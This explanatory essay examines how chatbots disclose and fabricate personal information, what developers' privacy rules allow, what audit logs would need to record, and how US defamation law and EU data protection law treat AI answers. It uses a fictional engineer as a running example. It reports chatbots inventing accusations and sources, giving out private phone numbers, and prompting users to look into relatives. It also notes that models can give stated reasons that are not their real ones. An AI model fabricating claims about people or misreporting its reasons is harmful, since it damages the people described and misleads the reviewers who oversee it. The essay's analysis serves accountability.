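The researchers also built an agent to compile profiles. With three of the four models they tried, it gathered between 70 and 101 facts about each person for less than $3. Even a fairly accurate profile of this length contains many errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93% of about 96 facts were correct, which leaves about seven false ones per person. With GPT-4.1, about 21 of 101 would be false.

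Refusals depended on the product as much as on the model. Gemini's deep research mode refused every request, but the same model refused only 3% of the time when it powered the researchers' agent. Some of the refusals without search may have occurred because the model had no information about the person, rather than to protect privacy.

These results probably overstate the risk to someone like Haldwick. Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists as a worst case, because their publications and staff pages leave an unusually full public record. But the models they tested are now old, and newer ones are better at searching.

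### Public facts that become private when combined

Some of the information in a profile is not stated on any page. Chen and colleagues distinguish facts that a page states, facts that a reader can infer from one page, and conclusions that depend on several pages. The port's website might state Haldwick's job title. A trade magazine might mention that she joined the port straight from university twenty years ago, which lets a reader infer her approximate age. A running club's results and a school newsletter thanking parent volunteers might together reveal that she has a child and where she spends her Saturday mornings. The club and the school each had an ordinary reason to publish, and neither was writing for strangers interested in her routine.

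In a survey of 60 people, respondents considered conclusions drawn from several sources the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether looking into someone's public information invades that person's privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Many seem to object to the finished profile without being sure that any single step in making it was wrong.

A source requirement would only partly prevent this kind of profile. If every claim needs a supporting page, a chatbot could not state Haldwick's Saturday routine, because no single page contains it. It could still list the running results and the newsletter, each with an accurate link, and leave the landlord to infer the routine. A limit on profiles therefore has to apply to the whole answer as well as to each sentence.

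Deleting the original posts may not help much either. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI tools that gather public information kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the posts the information came from. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms. Some never replied, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it planned to address the issue.

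A chatbot can suggest looking up personal information before anyone asks for it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that after a mother shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family. A rule that covers only how a chatbot responds to requests would miss this kind of suggestion.

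Other reported incidents involve phone numbers. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months meant for pharmacies and other businesses. Both chatbots had given out his personal number as the businesses' number. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of an article by Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review*, described a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's AI had reportedly misdirected them.

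The answer in the engineer's case was both an error and a disclosure, because it falsely attributed a real, private number to a pharmacy. Radar Digital reported that experts were investigating where the mistake came from. The source could have been an old business listing, a memorised document or a made-up number that happened to be real. Each would need a different remedy, and the answer alone doesn't show which it was.

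### What developers' rules allow

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, requires them to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even when anyone could find those details on the web. Context partly determines what counts as private or sensitive. For public figures, the models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

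If a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model should give the office number, and refusing would break the rules. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal number, the model should decline, though it may ask why the user wants to get in touch and suggest an official channel. Lying about the purpose gains the user little, because the model would direct them to the mayor's office either way. The model may also list estate agents with their business contact details, but it must not compile the home addresses of a company's employees, even if someone has leaked them.

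Under OpenAI's rule, models should use citations "when possible" to validate any personal data they provide, but a source is neither sufficient nor necessary for disclosure. A model must withhold Haldwick's home address even if it finds the address on a public page, and it may give a public official's office number without a link if no citation is possible.

The rule also leaves little room for context. OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, for which it allows no exception for informational or historical purposes. A historian studying how courts sentenced teenagers could get Haldwick's file only if the model decided that an old conviction wasn't sensitive. The one exception is for material that users supply themselves. A landlord who pastes the court file into the chat can ask for a summary, but a link to the file doesn't qualify, because the model may not fetch restricted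 material from it.

OpenAI places the privacy rule at the top level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. The company has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, and the summaries of those changes in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention privacy. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the models follow it. OpenAI calls the document partly a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and says it is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

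Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model, says Claude should avoid helping someone "make defamatory claims about real people." According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, users may not use the company's products to violate privacy law, for instance by sharing personal information without consent, or to collect private information such as non-public contact details or health data without permission. The help page *Using agents according to our usage policy* adds that users may not have agents compile profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. That ban would cover a profile of Haldwick's family life but probably not a summary of her engineering projects.

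An older, undated privacy text from Anthropic described training Claude not to repeat personal data that it might have picked up in training, "even if prompted", and called for particular care with people who are not public figures. That instruction doesn't obviously cover a page the model has just retrieved. Anthropic's *Model training notice* acknowledges that the company may also receive personal data in the content that web search providers return.

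Under these provisions, disclosure depends on the type of information, the person's consent, their public role and the likely harm, but none of them requires a source. This leaves much of the judgment about context to the model. Without a record of how the model applied the rule, an outsider can see only whether it answered.

### What a reviewer would need

To check an answer about a person after the fact, a reviewer would need six things:

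- the question, with any instructions the operator had given the model
- the search queries the chatbot sent
- the pages it received, as they stood at that moment
- the passage behind each claim
- the rule the chatbot applied, and which version of it
- the reason it gave for answering, leaving something out or refusing

Suppose a boatyard manager is thinking of hiring Haldwick and asks a chatbot whether she was ever in trouble at the port. The chatbot answers that auditors investigated her over missing money and links to a newspaper article. It doesn't mention the coat. The table compares what a full record of this answer might contain with what a reviewer could reconstruct if the chatbot had written the same sentence from memory.

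| Item | Record of the answer with search | The same answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The manager's words, the time and the operator's instructions | The same |
| Queries | Her name with "port engineer", then her name with "missing money", a phrase from the first set of results | None |
| Pages | The newspaper article as copied at 9 a.m., the port's staff page, the court file and a profile of the swimmer | None |
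| Passage | The sentence in the 9 a.m. copy reporting that auditors investigated her | A guess at which training documents mattered |
| Rule | An accusation against a private individual needs a supporting page; leave out old convictions unrelated to the question | The same, if the developer applied a rule and logged it |
| Reason | The article supports the accusation; the conviction is 25 years old and has nothing to do with the port | Whatever the model wrote, with no pages to compare it with |

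The newspaper corrected its article at noon. A reviewer who opens the link on Wednesday will read that the auditors interviewed everyone in Haldwick's department, and might conclude that the chatbot exaggerated. The stored copy shows that the chatbot accurately reported an outdated article. Fetching the page again before repeating the accusation would have prevented the error, but teaching the model to paraphrase more carefully wouldn't have.

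The reviewer can then assess the decision to disclose. The chatbot followed its rule, which allowed an accusation if one page supported it. The reviewer may think the rule is too weak and that a chatbot should look for the outcome of an investigation before telling a prospective employer about it. That is a criticism of whoever wrote the rule. Without the record, it would be hard to tell whether the rule was bad or the model had ignored a good rule.

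The record also shows that the chatbot read the court file and left it out, which was arguably the most considerate thing it did. The answer alone doesn't show that decision. ChatGPT cites only a small fraction of the pages it retrieves, so a record of only the cited pages would omit most of what a chatbot saw and chose not to use.

Chatbots should also record why they refuse to answer. If Haldwick were running for mayor and a chatbot declined to discuss the audit, a voter couldn't tell whether it had found nothing, confused her with the swimmer, or found the article and deliberately withheld it. Critics of contextual rules worry most about the last possibility.

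If the answer came from memory, the reviewer could ask the same version of the model the same question many times, provided the developer had kept that version. The model probably learned an accusation that appears every time and probably invented one that changes. The reviewer could also search for the training documents behind the accusation, but such searches often fail even in small controlled tests, and finding the right document wouldn't show whether the model had misremembered it.

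Even when a chatbot answers from memory, the developer could log the question, the rule and the stated reason. With retrieval, the log can also include the evidence the chatbot was given. This helps a lot when a reviewer is checking whether a source supported a claim. It helps less when the dispute is about whether the boatyard manager should have been told the claim at all, because the log contains only what he chose to reveal about himself.

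### Weaknesses of the record

Web pages change, so a link and a time are not enough, as the newspaper example shows. The developer could store a full copy of every page, which is the most useful option for a reviewer and the most intrusive for everyone mentioned on those pages. It could store only the passages the chatbot relied on, but then the reviewer couldn't see whether the next paragraph cleared Haldwick. Or it could store a hash, a short code calculated from the page's contents. If the newspaper later produces its original version, the reviewer can use the hash to confirm that this was what the chatbot read, but can't use it to recreate the page if the newspaper has kept no copy.

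The recorded reasons may also not be the real ones. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes the rest of its text, so it can give a sensible explanation for a decision that something else caused. Citations already have this problem, since a model can attach one to a claim it took from memory. Anthropic wants Claude not to lie about its reasoning, but a reviewer can't tell from that aim whether a particular explanation is true.

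A complete record does let a reviewer test the chatbot's explanation. Suppose the chatbot said it omitted Haldwick's conviction because the conviction was old. The reviewer can run the request again with the stored pages, changing the date of the conviction from 25 years ago to last year. If the chatbot still leaves it out, age was probably not the deciding factor. The reviewer can also change the crime or replace Haldwick's name with a celebrity's. Each version would need many repeats because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. This test requires the original pages and the original model, so it can't be done for an answer from memory, which has no pages to alter.

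Claude may not give a reason for declining a task, because Anthropic requires it only to be open about not helping. Leaving out the reason can be sensible, since "I won't discuss her conviction" reveals the conviction. A developer could keep the explanation in a log that the user doesn't see. The rule may also be hard to obtain, because Anthropic uses some of its more specialised guidelines in training "without broad publication". Anthropic says its published principles should be able to explain any such guideline, but an outside reviewer would find it hard to check whether Claude had followed one they had never read.

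Outsiders rarely see logs of any kind. The boatyard manager has the answer and its links, but Haldwick has neither and doesn't know the conversation took place. If she doesn't get the job, she may never connect the rejection with a chatbot. European law gives people some rights to learn where a company got their data, but she would have to suspect something before she could ask. Researchers such as Amani and colleagues can study conversations that users donate, but donations don't help a person someone else asked about.

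Outside researchers can measure some things without the logs. Chen and colleagues tested commercial chatbots with people who had consented, and measured how often each system refused and how much of its output was true. They could not tell whether a chatbot refused because of a privacy rule or because it lacked information. An auditor with access to a sample of real records could find out, and could check a complaint like Haldwick's without showing her the manager's side of the conversation.

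The most serious objection is that the logs are themselves personal data. They contain the user's question, which may itself be revealing, and pages about the person the user asked about. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody has confirmed that anyone accessed them maliciously. Even without a leak, other people can sometimes obtain a user's conversations through workplace tools, court proceedings or public sharing, according to *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

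An audit log would be more sensitive than an ordinary chat log because it would also record what the chatbot withheld. The entry for the boatyard manager's question would contain the court file and a note that the conviction was too old to mention. After millions of requests, such notes would give anyone who stole the log an index of facts judged too private to disclose.

Developers could reduce this risk by keeping full records only for refusals and for the answers most likely to do harm, such as accusations. They could delete the rest within days and store the withheld material separately, where fewer employees can reach it. But if Haldwick learns about the answer six months later, the record that would explain it may be gone. She might reasonably want both protection from a leak and preserved evidence, but the developer has to choose between them.

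### Whether readers check the links

An audit happens after the answer has reached someone. Readers could catch errors earlier by opening the cited links, as supporters of citations hope, but the best available experiment suggests that most won't. It also suggests that a link can make readers more trusting whether or not they look at it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* and let each of them ask ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each group saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some groups got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

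Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it further. A link to the port's home page could therefore make an invented claim about a person's dismissal more believable, even if the page has nothing to do with the claim.

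Participants rarely checked the links. Of the 1,976 answers that had at least one citation, they checked a citation in 193, or 9.8%. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment. The website counted a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the page's address. The experiment doesn't show how many people went on to read a page, but the number can hardly be higher than the number who looked at the address.

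People who checked a citation gave the answer lower ratings. When they checked random links, the average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the extra trust the link had created, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose when to check.

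A random link is also easier to spot than the bad citations that chatbots usually produce. Someone who asks about tides will notice a link to a recipe site. But chatbots usually cite pages on the right subject, even when those pages don't support the claim. If a chatbot cites the port's own staff page for a false claim about Haldwick, only someone who reads the page will notice the problem.

The participants asked general questions on an unfamiliar website, and nothing depended on the answers. A manager about to hire someone might check more carefully, particularly if the answer contains an accusation, or less carefully if rushing through many applicants. The experiment doesn't cover either situation. It is also more than two years old, and people may have since become more wary of chatbots or more used to them.

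If people checked answers about Haldwick at the rate in the experiment, about 900 of every 1,000 readers of a false claim would not look at the address cited for it. The other 100 or so might find the mistake, but this would help other readers only if someone reported it and the developer acted on the report. On Wikipedia, a reader who finds a mistake can edit the article and correct it for later readers.

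## What courts and data protection law require

Neither American defamation law nor European data protection law requires a chatbot to cite its sources. Under both, liability depends more on whether the claim is false and on what the company behind the chatbot did once it knew. An employer who believes a false answer about Nora Haldwick, the fictional harbour engineer, may turn her down for a job without opening the cited link. She could then sue the company or complain to a regulator. Judges in Illinois and Munich have rejected Google's argument that its links should protect it because users can check them.

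### What a person has to prove in an American court

Defamation means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Each American state has its own defamation law. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists what a person suing there must show: the statement is defamatory, it reached a third party, it refers to the person suing, the third party would understand it as defamatory, and it caused an injury.

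The statement must have reached someone other than the person it describes, a requirement lawyers call "publication." If Haldwick asks a chatbot about herself and reads that she stole from the port, that isn't publication. She would have to show that another user was shown the claim, which is harder than with a newspaper because a chatbot writes each answer for one person.

She would also have to show fault. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A public figure, such as a minister or a film star, has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that it acted out of spite. The US Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of public officials. The standard also applies to limited-purpose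 public figures, who have joined a particular public debate, when the statement concerns that debate.

A public figure has to prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot, since no employee writes or reads an answer before the user sees it. Adams notes that a plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a fabricated story, a wildly improbable one, a motive to harm, or a refusal to acknowledge a suspected error. Courts have also treated a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice.

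Internet companies often escape such cases through Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues that Section 230 does not protect text that a company's own AI generates. Google did not dispute in its motion against Starbuck that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that point.

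### Three American lawsuits

| Case | What the AI system told users | Source it pointed to | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | A real lawsuit that did not accuse him | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | An activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault, among other things | Allegedly, sources that don't exist | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
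| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence | Wikipedia, which allegedly did not report this | The judge let most of the case continue in September 2026 |

Only the Georgia judge has ruled on evidence. A judge decides a motion to dismiss before the two sides exchange evidence and has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so Starbuck and Keene have not proved their allegations.

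A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the summary falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host who often discusses gun rights, as a defendant. Walters sued OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) called his case apparently the first to accuse a chatbot of defamation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the journalist's link, and produced the false summary only after further questions. The journalist learned within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and never published it.

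The judge ruled against Walters for three independent reasons, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not show any damage. The judge wrote that the journalist knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up and had seen repeated warnings, in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

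Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the judge rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, making a company pay for every error however careful it had been, whereas Georgia law requires negligence. The judge also considered Walters at least a limited-purpose public figure, so Walters had to prove actual malice. Walters relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

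The ruling gives companies a reason to display warnings, but it depends heavily on the reader having been suspicious from the start. A landlord who asks a chatbot about Haldwick may know much less about the chatbot's faults, and has no lawsuit to check the answer against.

### When the company has had a warning

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Google over 22 statements that its AI systems allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He alleges that the statements were entirely made up, and Google has not argued that any of them is true.

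Unlike Walters, Starbuck alleges that the company knew. In December 2023 he complained on the social network X about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and he complained again in February 2024. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

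Google objected that the complaint didn't make clear which statements the letters identified, and that the letters had gone to lawyers rather than engineers. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the statements in the complaint and reached people who could have stopped them. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is reasonably conceivable, an unusually low bar, so her ruling gives little indication of whether Starbuck will win. Volokh, who thought some of Starbuck's other points were weak, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough to show actual malice.

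The alleged invention of sources could also count against Google. Adams listed it among the facts that can support a finding of actual malice, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice. But a person who invents a source normally knows it is fake. Here a model allegedly generated the sources, so Starbuck will probably have to connect them to what people at Google knew or ignored. His letters may help him do that.

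Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams would not rule out, before seeing evidence, that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. The Volokh Conspiracy calls such "admissions" red herrings. A language model can produce an exact number or a confession without access to any supporting record, so Starbuck will need Google's logs or testimony from actual readers.

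Google also relied on its warnings, as OpenAI had. Adams declined to consider them yet, because nothing before her showed which warnings users had seen. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. A reader's scepticism, like that of the journalist in Georgia, might therefore protect a company less in Delaware.

### A link that doesn't contain the claim

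James Keene's lawsuit raises the question of citations most directly. Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. He helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in return for a pardon, and the authorities later expunged his conviction. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Thomas Durkin's September ruling.

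Keene alleges that four AI Overviews made false claims about him in May and June 2025. Searches for his net worth allegedly returned claims that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Each overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim. Hall appears in the same story, so the system may have mixed up the two men, but nobody has established how the error happened. Durkin let the case continue over the three overviews about a life sentence, but not over the fourth, which described Keene as a convicted drug trafficker.

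Google argued that users could easily have found the mistake by following the link. Durkin replied that a link to a correct source does not by itself cure a defamatory statement. Many users would have no reason to doubt the overview and would not read further. This fits the experiment in which people checked a citation for only about a tenth of the answers that had one. Durkin also argued that citations make an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, so more research seems unnecessary.

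He distinguished the Georgia case on similar grounds. The journalist there had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen plenty of signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts. Google says every overview carries a warning about mistakes, but Keene's lawyer ran test searches that showed none. The court can't resolve that dispute until it has the evidence.

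Keene says he complained on 27 May and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time. His amended complaint of October 2026 alleges that the errors continued. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the claim that he had a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, and that later overviews called him a gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". Keene denies both. As a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice, and he argues that Google showed it by failing to make an adequate correction for seventeen months. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

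Other plaintiffs have sued over AI summaries that allegedly overstated the accusations in real, published documents, as The Volokh Conspiracy described in June 2026. These suits differ from *Walters*, which concerned pure invention, and from *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Bing merged two men with similar names. Volokh points out that newspapers often face claims of this kind. If a chatbot turns an interview with auditors into an investigation of Haldwick, a link to the newspaper article lets readers see where the story came from, but her lawyer can also use the article to prove the exaggeration.

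### Google's own words, according to a Munich court

Under long-standing German case law, a search engine operator normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it cannot check the whole web and people need search engines to find anything there. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews.

Two related publishing companies brought the case. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for their online shop. When a user ran that search, the overview began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps and other dishonest practices, and gave advice on what to do. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and that warning did not mention the publishers.

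The court held that Google was directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. The system had weighed the search results, organised them under its own headings and written an answer in its own words. Above all, it had connected the publishers with disreputable companies, which none of the linked pages did. Google could not use the protection the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content. Under the German rule the court applied, the publishers did not need to prove Google was at fault.

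Google pointed to online reviews and forum posts by dissatisfied customers, and the court accepted that some of the other accusations, such as demanding payment from people who had already paid, might have come from them. But German law puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim, and anonymous reviews did not show that these claims were true. Google had also put the complaints into its own words without checking them. A chatbot that accurately cites a review accusing Haldwick of theft could face the same problem.

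The court rejected Google's argument that readers could check the links and compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the headline. The court applied the same reasoning to an overview that gave readers no reason to doubt it.

The court was also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious errors, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over statements those sites had never made. The court reasoned that Google could investigate, at least by comparing its overview with the pages it used.

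Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. How far the theory will spread is uncertain. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly and on limited evidence. The evidence here included a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. The publishers also lost on two points, including a claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it.

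According to So, Google told Reuters that the case involved "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. Google said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal, so a higher court may rule differently.

The case concerned companies, which have no rights under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Haldwick is a person, so in Germany she could rely on both similar protection for her reputation and the GDPR.

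### What Europeans can ask a company to do with their data

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable living person, including false information. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data.

| Provision | What it requires of the controller | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Article 5 | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date; take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay | Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data |
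| Information and access, Articles 14 and 15 | Tell people what data it holds about them and, if it got the data elsewhere, from what source | An access request covers only "available" information about the source |
| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay | The person has to know about the error |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on certain grounds, for example when it is no longer needed or its use was unlawful | Exceptions include freedom of expression and information |

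A company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex.

The right to know the source comes closest to requiring provenance, but only the person described has it. If a chatbot tells a landlord that Haldwick left the port after a dispute, Haldwick, but not the landlord, has the right to ask the company where it got that claim. If the claim came from a web page and the company kept a record, it could name the page. If the claim came from the model's weights, the company may reply that it has no information about the source, and Haldwick would have to argue that it should have kept that information.

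The privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for Max Schrems. The complaint relied on the rules on accuracy and access. The Austrian authority passed it to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI provides ChatGPT to Europeans through an Irish company. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

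noyb filed the second complaint in Norway that month for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. This time it directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office was not solely responsible for decisions about the product. It asked the Norwegian authority for a fine as well as deletion and further training. By noyb's account, the authority has yet to decide.

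These cases could decide how much legal protection a warning about errors gives AI companies in Europe. noyb argues that a company cannot escape the duty of accuracy by telling users that its product makes mistakes. That seems to be the right reading of Article 5, which has no exception for data that comes with a warning. It is less clear what counts as a "reasonable step" when a model invents a claim as it writes. Searching before answering, declining to answer and checking accusations could all qualify, and a regulator could demand any of them without requiring a visible citation.

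### Whether the weights contain personal data

Holmen's request for deletion also depends on what the law counts as stored data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that models store no personal data, so people cannot demand correction or deletion of the model itself. It said they can still use their rights over what a chatbot receives and produces.

In a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish authority, the European Data Protection Board said that not every model is anonymous and set out a test for deciding which ones are. A developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting someone's data from the model and the likelihood of getting it through ordinary questions, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment has to cover all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

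The Board's test fits the technical evidence better, because researchers have recovered personal data from models that no longer revealed it when asked directly. Hamburg's argument is strongest for claims like the murders, which the model probably never stored. It is weaker for facts that a model repeats reliably, such as a well-known person's birthplace, because a user can extract them by asking.

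The choice between the two views matters most for models that anyone can download. OpenAI controls what ChatGPT shows, so even under Hamburg's view Holmen can demand that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from producing the story. The developer of a downloadable model doesn't control the chatbots that others run with it. If the weights contain no personal data, Haldwick would have to approach every business that runs the model. If they do, she could also ask the developer, though the developer could not change the copies people already have.

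Neither document settles the matter, and courts can depart from both. Hamburg offered its paper as a contribution to debate, and the Board left the assessment of each model to the national authorities.

### Removing a true page from the results for a name

European law can also restrict claims that are true and well sourced. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover the social security debts of Mario Costeja González. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although he had settled the matter long before. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority. It let the newspaper keep the notices, which a government ministry had ordered it to print, but told Google to remove the links.

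The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, supported that approach in *Google Spain* in 2014. It held that a search engine is responsible for its own use of personal data, separately from the websites it links to. A person can therefore ask it to remove a page from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or no longer relevant, even if the page is accurate and lawful. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which may prevail if the person has a role in public life.

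In *Google Spain*, the court stressed that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have put together otherwise. A chatbot's profile does this more thoroughly, since the user doesn't have to read the pages. The case concerned lists of links, so it applies to a chatbot's answer only by analogy, but the analogy is strong.

Haldwick could use this right to ask Google to stop searches for her name from returning the court file on the coat she stole at nineteen. If Google agreed, the file would stay online, and a historian could still find it by searching for the court's old theft cases. A chatbot makes this compromise harder to maintain because it writes its own search queries. It might find the file by searching for thefts near the port instead of her name, then add the conviction to an answer about her.

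In 2022, the same court ruled that someone who wants a search engine to remove a page as inaccurate must provide evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but only evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. They don't have to win a case against the website first. For Haldwick, a letter from the port confirming that she was never under investigation might be enough.

### How a complaint changes a company's position

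None of these rules requires a citation, and a citation is not enough to comply with any of them. A chatbot can correctly name a minister from memory without breaking the rules, and a company can be liable for a false accusation even if it links to a source. Citations are still useful when someone complains. A company that has stored the page behind each claim can check the claim against that page, as the Munich court expected Google to do, and can tell the person where the claim came from.

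Notice of an error has a more direct legal effect, but that effect differs between the systems.

| Rule | Before a complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US defamation, private individual | The company is liable if it was careless | Ignoring the complaint can be evidence of carelessness |
| US defamation, public figure | Knowledge or recklessness is hard to prove | Repeating the claim can be evidence of either, if the complaint reached the people responsible |
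| The Munich court's approach | The court left open whether Google already has a duty to check | Google must check the overview against its sources, even if the error isn't obvious |
| GDPR | The duty of accuracy already applies | The company must correct inaccurate data without undue delay |

The fix required of the company is harder to define for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a model can express the same falsehood in new words. By the time of the Munich hearing, Google's overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publishers with a similar company. LG München I still granted the injunction, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that the old claims would return. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation.

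Complaining can also be awkward, as the publishers found. They sent Google a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers had lawyers and knew exactly what the overview contained, but Haldwick may have neither advantage.
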